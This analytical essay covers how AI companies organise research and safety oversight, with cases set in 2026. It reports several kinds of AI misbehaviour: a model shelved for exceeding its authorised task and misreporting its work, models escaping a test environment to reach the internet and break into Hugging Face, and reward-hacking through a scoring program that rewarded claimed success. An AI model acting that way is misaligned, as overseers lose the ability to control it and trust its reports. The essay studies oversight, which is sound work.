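In 1959, the economist Richard Nelson gave a different reason why companies underinvest in basic research. It often produces knowledge that other companies can use for free, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth $300 million to the whole industry. Its expected value is $30 million, so it is worth funding for the industry as a whole. But a company that expects to capture only a quarter of that value would get back $7.5 million on average, so it would sensibly turn the project down.

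A company can capture more of a discovery's value if it has many products that might use it or can keep it secret. Both are often true of large AI companies. One Gemini model serves Google's search features, its chatbot and its cloud customers, so a better training method benefits all of them. By Nelson's reasoning, these companies should be more willing than most to pay for basic research on their main model, and less willing to publish it. They have much less reason to pay for research on an alternative to that model, since it may take ten years to be useful and a competitor may be the one to use it.

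### Why an isolated lab can fail too

When a lab works far from any product, on the other hand, its discoveries may never reach anyone in the company who could use them. The usual example is Xerox, whose PARC laboratory invented the graphical user interface that Apple and Microsoft later profited from. FAIR had some of the same trouble before Meta asked it to supply research to TBD Lab.

Google chose not to build a separate research lab. In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012), Google employees Spector, Norvig and Petrov described how the company blurred the line between research and engineering. Typically, a single team explored an idea, wrote software close to production quality from the first day, and helped run the resulting service. Ideas were unlikely to get lost between departments because there was no handover. Small teams could also test their ideas on real data and real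 users, at a scale few other research projects could match.

Projects moved in both directions between research and engineering under this system. Researchers built Google Translate and kept running it as a service. Work on YouTube's recommendations began in engineering groups and moved to the research team, which used different and perhaps deeper methods. Some of Google's most influential papers came from engineers who built tools they needed that did not yet exist. One such tool was MapReduce, a system for spreading a computation across many machines.

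Spector and colleagues tried to "factorize" long-term research into shorter steps with measurable results, each of which might be useful on its own. They admitted that this suits a field where great results build up from many small ones, and that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. They also thought their system probably favoured incremental research, and that people so close to users could easily miss new developments. These admissions are fairly credible because they were recommending their own employer's system to others. Google's late start on coding agents, thirteen years later, is close to what they warned about.

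Google soon supplemented this approach by buying DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's AlphaFold team lasted eight years and produced more than 200 million predictions of protein structures, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. That project would have been hard to divide into steps that each improved a Google product. So one of the clearest successes of long-term AI research came from a lab that a product company owned and funded but mostly left alone.

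The argument for the integrated approach is stronger than it was in 2012 because of large language models. Researchers can study how such a model learns only if they have its training data, its intermediate versions and a great many chips. Someone outside the company can test the finished model, but can't repeat part of its training with one thing changed. This is a strong argument against isolating researchers, but a weaker one for putting them under a product manager, because a company could give a separate lab the same access. It might not do so, however, when the training team is short of chips.

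### Evidence from older industries

Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared centralised companies, where the heads of research labs report to headquarters, with decentralised ones, where they report to the managers of particular businesses. Centralised companies' inventions had a larger and broader influence on later technology, judging by citations in later patents. The results were mixed on whether their researchers drew on a wider range of technologies. Headquarters had more influence on the outcome when it controlled the research budget as well as the reporting lines.

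In a follow-up, *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) studied what happens when companies change their structure. They used annual surveys from the 1990s to measure how much of the research budget came from headquarters at 96 large American companies. After headquarters took over more of the budget, more inventors began patenting with colleagues they hadn't worked with before. In companies with better-connected inventors, patents had broader influence and drew on more fields. Giving budgets back to the divisions seemed to make little difference. The new collaborations explained only about 13 to 18 per cent of the link between budgets and results, and Argyres and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. A company might centralise its budget because it has already decided to do broader research.

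These findings support Google's decision to pool its two AI groups, but they are less helpful on whether research should be near products. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are both central labs in the sense that their heads report to the chief executive. But scholars think central labs do well because their staff work for the whole company instead of one product line. Google gave its central lab a product line when it moved the Gemini app there, and the studies don't cover central labs that have one.

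*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) is the most often cited evidence for separation under shared leadership. It examines 35 attempts at breakthrough products or services in 15 business units across nine industries.

| How the company organised the attempt | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Within the ordinary departments | 7 | 25% |
| A cross-functional team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
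| An independent unit outside both the organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| A separate unit under the company's existing senior managers | 15 | More than 90% |

(A quarter of seven is not a whole number, so at least one of the published figures must be approximate.)

Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, is one of their two main examples of a separate unit under shared leadership. In 1991 its president cancelled dozens of small research projects on ordinary lenses and put the whole corporate research budget into six ambitious ones. Each new unit had its own staff, finances and methods, and one was in a different country. But the units' leaders all reported to one vice president who knew the old business well, and these leaders sat in on the president's executive meetings. Annual sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion over ten years.

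USA Today first ran its online news service as a completely independent unit. The service started in 1995 on a different floor from the newspaper, with staff from outside, and soon ran short of cash because print executives saw it as a competitor. In 2000 the publisher kept the units separate but gave their leaders a joint bonus and a daily meeting. The service became profitable enough to help the company through the collapse of internet advertising. A research lab that is independent of the main business can likewise end up with nobody in that business who wants to help it.

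The difference in success rates is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison could still mislead because companies probably give a separate unit and a senior sponsor to the projects they consider most promising. O'Reilly and Tushman partly address this problem by looking at projects that changed structure midway. Seven of the eight that moved to a separate unit under shared leadership improved substantially, and two of the three that moved away from that structure got substantially worse. Some of the seven might have recovered anyway, since companies tend to reorganise projects that are going badly.

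Most of the attempts in the study were also efforts to launch something, and success was judged largely by commercial results or by practical lessons that the company put to use. A research group could fail by that measure for eight years before inventing something as important as the transformer. The study also found one exception to the advantage of separate units. When the new product would directly replace an existing one, projects in ordinary departments did just as well. The next Gemini directly replaces the current one, so the study gives Google little reason to separate the people working on it, but much more reason to separate people working on something that would not fit into Gemini at all. ByteDance's Seed Edge, which has its own chips and long assessment cycles but remains under the head of the model group, is probably the closest AI equivalent to what the study recommends.

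Corporate research had been shrinking for decades before language models, so products are not the only cause. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched 452,297 scientific articles with 4,068 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. New companies that published little explain part of the decline, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly, especially on their best work. Investors and acquirers came to value a company's scientific research less, but valued its patents about as much as before. In official figures, basic and applied research fell from 28 per cent of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21 per cent in 2009.

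Inventions still depended on science as much as before, and the science was just as recent. So companies apparently needed research but gained less from doing it themselves, probably because they could get it elsewhere. In a survey that Arora and colleagues cite, 49 per cent of innovating companies said their most important new product had come from an outside source.

AI companies can't use universities this way as easily, because universities can't afford to train the largest models. But they can use start-ups more easily than companies in almost any other industry can, by investing in them, buying them or hiring their founders. Google's stake in Jeff Dean's new company may be efficient, though counting only Google's own projects would make it look like a decline in corporate research.

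History also gives some reason to expect the richest companies to keep doing basic research. In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) studied American companies between 1945 and 1980 and found that, as universities and start-ups began to commercialise discoveries, only a small group of leading companies kept investing in basic science. They were more likely to be at the technological frontier, and they had more market power and government contracts. Google and Microsoft fit this description rather well, and much better than xAI, which is trying to catch up and pay for its chips.

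A company must also decide where to put its best people. The Wall Street study that Fortune raised in connection with Meta's hiring is *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, 2011). It counted analysts as stars if an influential magazine had named them to its annual list. According to strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams*, clients' ratings of the most prestigious firms fell once stars made up more than 44.6 per cent of the analysts. At less prestigious firms, the threshold was 70 per cent. Ratings probably fell because stars began to compete with each other and stopped sharing information.

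The exact thresholds don't apply to AI, which has no equivalent magazine ranking to identify stars, but a weaker conclusion seems reasonable. If each additional star adds less to a team that already has many, then moving another famous researcher from an older lab to the core training team may help the company less than it hurts the lab.

### What AI companies still publish

Counting papers is the easiest way to measure long-term research from outside. Spector and colleagues report that Google published 13 papers in 2003, 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011, and that people still criticised the company for publishing too little. Dror Poleg used OpenAlex, an index of research, and found that Alphabet and Microsoft published more AI articles than any other company between 2021 and 2025. His ranking relies on the affiliations listed on each article, so it doesn't measure quality or spending.

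The companies with the most papers have also become much more secretive about their most important models. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, training data and computing power from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes, parameter counts or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

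Google has an obvious reason to want secrecy after its experience with the transformer. In Nelson's terms, secrecy lets a company keep more of the value of its research, so it could even lead the company to do more. Arora and colleagues thought secrecy, rather than less research, was unlikely to be the main cause of the older decline in corporate papers, but it is a much more plausible explanation for AI since 2023. Mark Chen's claim that OpenAI has hundreds of exploratory projects could therefore be true even though there aren't hundreds of matching papers.

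Secrecy probably changes which projects people choose. A scientist who can publish can show that an idea was good even if no product team wanted it. Colleagues elsewhere may test it, and another lab may offer her a job because of it. If she can't publish, the only convincing proof that her work mattered is that it went into the company's next model. A six-month publication embargo may therefore harm unfashionable research more than the delay alone would suggest, although a rule that covers only strategic papers should leave much of that research unaffected. The embargo is a bigger nuisance for people working on the main model, whose results may be out of date in six months.

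Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that AI papers funded by the largest technology companies attract more citations than others, but are more insular and rely more on recent work. This is roughly what March's argument would lead us to expect, since people who refine a current method mostly need to read about that method. Another possible explanation is that the companies fund the fastest-moving topics, where older papers are less useful to anyone.

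Some of the open research may be moving to other countries. Stanford HAI reports that China accounted for 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. Chinese research was improving over those years in any case, so American secrecy explains at most part of the increase.

### Researchers who leave for research-only companies

Several of the best-known scientists in the field have decided that a large company is the wrong place for their next work. They include Ilya Sutskever, David Silver, Dean and LeCun, whose new company is AMI Labs. Dean explained to The New York Times that outside a public company, his team might make decisions that are "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). An engineer who stayed at Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that many colleagues were upset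 about losing some of the lab's separation from Alphabet.

These departures are decent evidence that senior researchers consider their freedom limited, because people like Dean left Google even though they can get more computing power there than almost anywhere else. They don't prove it, because a founder can also become extremely rich, and a scientist with new investors has good reason to describe the old employer as too commercial. The evidence is also skewed, since most researchers who think their company does enough long-term work stay and don't give interviews.

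Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a company trying to avoid products. It has kept that plan, but Sutskever has become less certain about it. In a November 2025 podcast interview, he saw merit in avoiding market pressure but said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does.

AMI Labs has left itself more time for long-term research. It works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop rather than the next word. When it raised about $1 billion in March 2026, it had no product, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and could take years to reach commercial uses. But it still intends to reach them, and it had already agreed to give Nabla, a medical software company that LeBrun co-founded, early access to its technology.

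Most other research start-ups have not sold anything yet, but this is weak evidence that their research is independent of products. The 29 that The Economist counted were all less than about two years old, and many ordinary start-ups have nothing to sell at that age either.

The older cases are less encouraging. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as companies or non-profits devoted mainly to research, and all three now run chatbots. They needed more and more computing power, and either customers or a rich owner had to pay for it. Safe Superintelligence's reported $8 billion would last about eight months at the rate Anthropic was spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

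A research-only company doesn't need to spend at that rate, because it has no new Claude to release every few months. If Sutskever or LeCun has an idea that works at small scale, a billion dollars is a lot of money to test it with. If the idea is good, they would then want to try it at the size of a frontier model. They would have to persuade investors to pay for that before there were any sales, find a large company as a partner, or start selling something. A research-only company can probably protect an idea through its first few years better than Google or OpenAI can, but it is much less clear that it can stay research-only once the idea succeeds.

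### Have integrated labs produced most of the advances?

Companies that sell AI have been responsible for most of the recent progress, which is evidence against the view that long-term research needs distance from products. Stanford HAI found that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. That figure slightly overstates the case, because "industry" includes start-ups with few or no customers, and a notable model may contain no new idea. But OpenAI, for example, developed its reasoning models while it was running ChatGPT. These models were a real change of method, and other companies spent months trying to copy them. No research-only company has yet shown anything of similar importance.

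Money is surely part of the explanation. The companies that sell AI own or rent most of the chips used for frontier research, so they would probably lead however they arranged their departments. A fair comparison would be with a separate lab that had the same computing power, and the closest example is DeepMind before the merger. It did extremely well at Go and protein structure, but OpenAI was the first to turn language models into something the public wanted.

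Jerry Tworek's time at OpenAI is a more useful comparison because the person and the company are the same. His work on reasoning models succeeded there, close to a very large consumer product, while his later work on continual learning stalled for lack of chips. Commercial pressure had grown in between, which must explain some of the difference. But the reasoning work also improved OpenAI's existing models within months, while continual learning competed with them for resources. John Langford had a similar complaint about Microsoft.

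If this reading of these cases is right, integrated labs can do excellent research as long as the current kind of model has plenty of room to improve. In 2026 it plainly did, and a company that had devoted half its chips to alternatives would probably have fallen behind. The arrangement would look much worse if progress slowed and the next improvement had to come from an idea nobody had properly tested.

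It may take some years to find out whether long-term research survives close to products. Argyres and colleagues found that changes in a company's structure affect its inventions only after a delay, as people gradually form new working relationships. AI research moves faster than the industries they studied, but a new method still takes time to go from a small experiment to a finished model. The advances of 2026 therefore depend a good deal on how these companies organised research in 2023 and 2024, before Meta cut jobs at FAIR, OpenAI closed Sora or Amazon shut its AGI Lab.

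## Where does safety research sit, and who can delay a model?

Most safety researchers at the leading AI companies work in the same lab as the people who train the models. Safety research covers making models behave as intended, understanding them and measuring their dangers. Safety researchers can test a model, advise against releasing it and sometimes block a stage of the work, but the final decision usually belongs to executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless both held models back in the autumn of 2026.

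### Inside the training team, beside it, or outside the lab

Suppose a model in training starts reporting tests it never ran. A safety researcher on the training team may notice within days, because she can examine each intermediate version. She may find the cause, such as a scoring program that rewards the model for claiming success, and have it changed before the run ends. But her manager has to deliver the model on time, and she may find it awkward to argue that her colleagues should stop. She affects the release date mainly by fixing problems early, which can bring the date forward.

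A separate safety team in the same lab has its own leader and more freedom to choose its questions. Anthropic's Alignment Science Team is an example, as was OpenAI's Superalignment team before the company dissolved it. Such a team could spend a year studying why models misreport their work. Its members can usually study unreleased models, though they may have to compete with the training team for chips. If the team's leader thinks a model isn't ready, she can tell the head of the lab directly, but the head can still release it.

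Review bodies outside the lab include board committees, company-wide compliance offices and independent testing organisations. Their members do not have to defend a launch, so they can recommend a delay more easily. However, they depend on the lab for information and may not see a model until it is nearly finished, when they can do little to fix it. Their influence on the release date comes mostly from formal powers. For example, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that in 2024 OpenAI let its board's Safety and Security Committee postpone a release until the model met safety criteria. An independent tester, by contrast, can usually only publish a critical report.

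Safety testers also need enough time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. In a few days, testers can discover that a model misbehaves, but they will rarely work out the cause.

Some recent arrangements try to combine independence with good access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that let staff from four outside organisations use OpenAI's intermediate model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will look for signs that a model could secretly work against its developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will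 look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses after post-training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work will resemble that of an embedded safety team.

Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access. Both companies talk about giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, but thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, because they have trade secrets to protect. These evaluators can tell the public much more than an ordinary tester could, but the published terms don't give them the power to stop a release.

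### Reporting lines and release authority

Release authority is the power to approve, delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release. Companies usually describe part of this authority in a safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if a model has them.

| Company | Where safety researchers work | Reporting line | Safety framework | Who can delay a model |
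|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably to Alexandr Wang; details since October 2026 unknown | Frontier AI Framework, first published in 2025 | Senior leaders; which ones is unknown |
| Microsoft | Inside MAI, with a company-wide responsible AI office outside it | MAI staff under Mustafa Suleyman; details unknown | Frontier Governance Framework; the code for MAI's models is a draft | Executive officers or people they appoint; Suleyman's share of the decision is unknown |
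| Google DeepMind | Separate teams inside the lab, with internal review councils | Probably to Koray Kavukcuoglu; details since August 2026 unknown | Frontier Safety Framework | Councils review the risks; who decides if they disagree with Kavukcuoglu is unknown |
| OpenAI | Inside the research organisation | Mia Glaese, then Mark Chen, then Sam Altman | Preparedness Framework, under revision since August 2026 | Management, on advice; a board committee can postpone a release |
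| Anthropic | Separate research teams inside the lab, and a Safeguards team | Exact lines unknown | Responsible Scaling Policy | Dario Amodei and other senior executives; the board's part in the 2026 delay is unknown |

OpenAI has explained its procedure in the most detail. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of them needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judged whether the safeguards were adequate, but management made the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk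 model without similar protections.

So the group that knew most about the risks could only advise. The board committee was a check on management, but its part-time directors would struggle to stop a release that both the advisers and the executives supported. The committee's power matters most when the advisers disagree with the executives and can appeal to the directors.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists the Alignment Science Team and the Frontier Red Team, which study emerging risks such as AI that does its own AI research, and the Safeguards team, which works with outside experts to test models against the company's usage rules. Anthropic also has a responsible scaling officer, who oversees its framework. In 2024 it gave that job to Jared Kaplan, who is also its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models unusually well, but he has to judge the risks of research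 he helps direct.

### Meta and the Virtue AI founders

In June 2026, Meta hired most of the leadership of Virtue AI, a start-up, to strengthen its safety work. Virtue AI sold companies software that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses and blocks harmful behaviour while a system is running. It had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reports that three of Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of their team.

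Li and Song were to work on the product side under Nat Friedman, and Koyejo at FAIR under Rob Fergus. The split made some sense, because Meta was about to release an agent to very many people, and securing a product is a different job from studying how agents fail. But none of the three was due to join TBD Lab, so if they found a fault that Meta could fix only in training, they would have had to persuade another team to fix it. Song did have the senior title of vice president of AI research, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026).

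By 2 October Meta was letting the whole group go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Gold that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and attributed this to clashing work styles. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

Stone's explanation may well be true. Founders used to running their own company often dislike working in a large one, and Meta had split this team in two. There is no public evidence that Meta objected to anything the team found. Still, the group left after little more than three months, ten days before Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest model. Three months is hardly enough time to learn how Meta trains its models, let alone change it. Meta hasn't said who took over the group's work.

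Wang attributes the Muse app's months-long delay to safety, so the episode doesn't show that Meta refuses to delay products. That delay overlapped with the Virtue AI team's time at Meta. But whoever made the decision seems to have been inside the company. This fits Mark Zuckerberg's view, reported by 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"*, that developers should set their own pace rather than have outside regulation set it.

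### Microsoft's draft code for MAI models

Suleyman's humanist superintelligence was mostly a set of principles until 14 September 2026, when his division, Microsoft AI, published a draft code of conduct for its models in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The code is guidance for training teams on how a model should behave. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must put the code first, then the policies of the business using the model, then the individual user's instructions.

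Microsoft has two sets of rules for its models that neither businesses nor users can switch off. One bans help with serious harms, such as biological weapons, offensive hacking and mass surveillance. The other concerns human control. A model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and stay within the task people have authorised. If a task conflicts with the rules, the model should drop it. Microsoft also promises that its models won't communicate in ways people can't readily understand, even in their private reasoning or with other AI agents, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

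These rules don't yet govern any model. Microsoft opened the draft code to public comment for six weeks and plans to publish a revised version by the end of the year to guide development from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and admits that written aims can't guarantee how a model will behave.

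Microsoft has started to build tests for 15 of the behaviours it wants. It breaks each one into smaller features that a grader can look for in an answer. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to stop in the middle of moving files. The agent should stop, but it shouldn't undo the completed moves unless asked. MAI-Thinking-1, one of Microsoft's own models, wrote the example conversations. That makes it easy to produce many of them, but they may miss situations that the model would not generate. Microsoft has asked the public where the code's language is "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

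It is less clear who would enforce the code. MAI's own training and evaluation staff, who work for Suleyman, will be the first to apply it. Microsoft intends the code to work alongside its company-wide Responsible AI Standard and, for the most capable models, its Frontier Governance Framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, executive officers or people they appoint make the final decision on whether to release a model with dangerous abilities. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its reviews before release.

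A model that could help someone build a weapon would therefore face a review outside MAI, but one that went beyond its instructions slightly too often might not, even though it would break one of the code's most important rules. Microsoft doesn't seem to have named anyone outside MAI who could stop a release for that reason alone. Microsoft could fix this in the revised version by stating which test results would block a release and who could grant an exception.

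### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's safety staff faced that kind of problem in September 2026. The company had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complex tasks with less human help, and planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

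*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI shelved the release because the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users accurately what it had done. The article also reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the earlier model on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's original report did not name.

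These faults don't fit neatly into the three categories of dangerous ability that OpenAI tracked in its 2025 framework. A model can misreport its work without knowing anything about viruses or hacking. So OpenAI seems to have delayed Astra because its staff judged that the model behaved too badly, not because a test result crossed a published threshold. It is encouraging that the company acted on a problem its older rules hardly covered, but relying on staff judgment means outsiders can't tell how bad the next model would have to be for OpenAI to shelve it.

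In July, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company then began to rewrite its framework. Glaese, who leads its safety teams, said staff could not continue training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

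The training halt is arguably stronger evidence of authority than the shelved release. It stopped researchers from working on the company's most important models, and customers had no particular reason to want it. OpenAI's commercial staff, however, might also have wanted to delay Astra, because a programming agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is a bad product. That delay was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

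OpenAI had moved its safety teams into the research organisation only that July, so the case is some evidence that embedded safety staff can get a model delayed. But it isn't public who made the final decision, or whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model. If Altman and Chen agreed with Jain from the start, we can't infer much from the case about what would happen if they disagreed.

OpenAI has since made the process more formal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before each move between stages. OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for its intended use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The review before internal use is probably the biggest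 improvement, because a model used by staff can already reach the company's code and internal messages.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic's delay came before training began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

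Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic seems to have delayed the run by choice, not because its own rules required it. In February 2026 the company had dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Futurism quotes the company's argument that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Nine months later it delayed a run without waiting for its competitors. This shows that Amodei is willing to accept some delay for safety, but not that anyone at Anthropic could have made him accept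 it.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pre-training and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying a run by more than a month to protect its weights. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

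In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pre-training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments and improving existing models in the meantime. When the large run starts in January, it will benefit from what they have learned.

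The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay would not be longer because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is usually only slightly worse.

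A simple calculation shows how this works. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one did, waiting w days to use it costs about

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of work at the new speed. With a 14-day wait and a model that speeds up research by 10 per cent, the loss is about 1.3 days. If the new model speeds it up by 50 per cent, the loss is 4.7 days. The wait therefore costs little while each model is a modest improvement, and more when progress is fastest, which is when a delay would be most useful.

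In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers all this hopelessly inadequate, like slowing down from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He is right that these steps hardly help if the aim is to give the world much more time before superintelligence, and Lifland also wants much longer delays. But Anthropic gave a narrower reason for postponing the run. If six weeks are enough to make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it even if it puts off dangerous abilities by only three days.

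### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on how these companies organise safety. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. They must review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use one extensively internally. They must also give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and pass those reports to their directors at least every three months.

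A company can meet all these duties without a separate safety team or a veto for its safety staff. It can also write one document for the state and use another to run the business. Thezvi complains that Anthropic did roughly this when it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations may be a bigger weakness. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train. If so, the duties attached to each new frontier model may not literally cover them.

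Congress could still replace state laws like this one. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei calls it a "hotly debated issue" whether a federal law should do so, and argues that states should mostly be free to go further. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. A court may therefore examine OpenAI's internal organisation more closely than any regulator has.

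The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers company structure in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the act's rules on these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused in 2025, so it has to show compliance in another way.

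Companies that sign the code must divide responsibility for severe risks among several people. The executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks they create. An executive who does not run research or products must support and monitor them. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process, and someone must check on the board's behalf that the process works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code gives none of them an explicit veto over a release, but it requires the company to decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.

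### Embedding or independence?

The best argument for embedding safety researchers is that many faults can be fixed only in training. An outside reviewer could have told OpenAI that Astra misreported its work, but could not have changed the rewards and examples that taught it to do so. People who work on the training run can also notice a fault while it is still easy to correct, and they know which questions to ask. A safety team that sees only finished models may spend years on problems the training team has already solved and miss new ones.

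The best argument for independence is that people who stand to lose from a delay shouldn't be the only judges of whether it is necessary. Evidence about a model's alignment is usually ambiguous. Even an honest manager who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and whose competitor is about to release another, will be tempted to read an unclear result as good news. Embedded researchers can come to share this optimism, since they worked on the model too.

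These arguments mostly concern different jobs, so a company can accept both. It can put the people who find and fix faults next to the training team, and give the decision whether to continue to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. The EU code partly does this by separating the executive who monitors risks from those who run research and products. OpenAI's board committee and outside evaluators also provide some separation, but the evaluators can't stop anything and the committee relies mostly on what the company tells it.

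The companies have done much more to embed safety researchers than to make the decision to delay a model independent. They have good commercial reasons to embed the researchers, because customers want models that follow instructions, but no such reason to let someone else delay a launch. Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic at least went along with the delays of 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive announced his company's delay himself. It would be a harder test if safety staff wanted to stop a model that customers liked and executives thought was safe, but no company has publicly described such a case.

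## How much safety research do these companies do, and have they kept their promises?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish far more safety research than other large AI companies, but outsiders can't tell what share of their staff or computing power goes to it. Their record of keeping promises is poor. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but by several accounts the team it set up got very little of it. Since then, four companies have weakened their pledges to stop work on dangerous models. Company structure seems to explain little of the differences between companies, though there are few to compare and the measures are rough.

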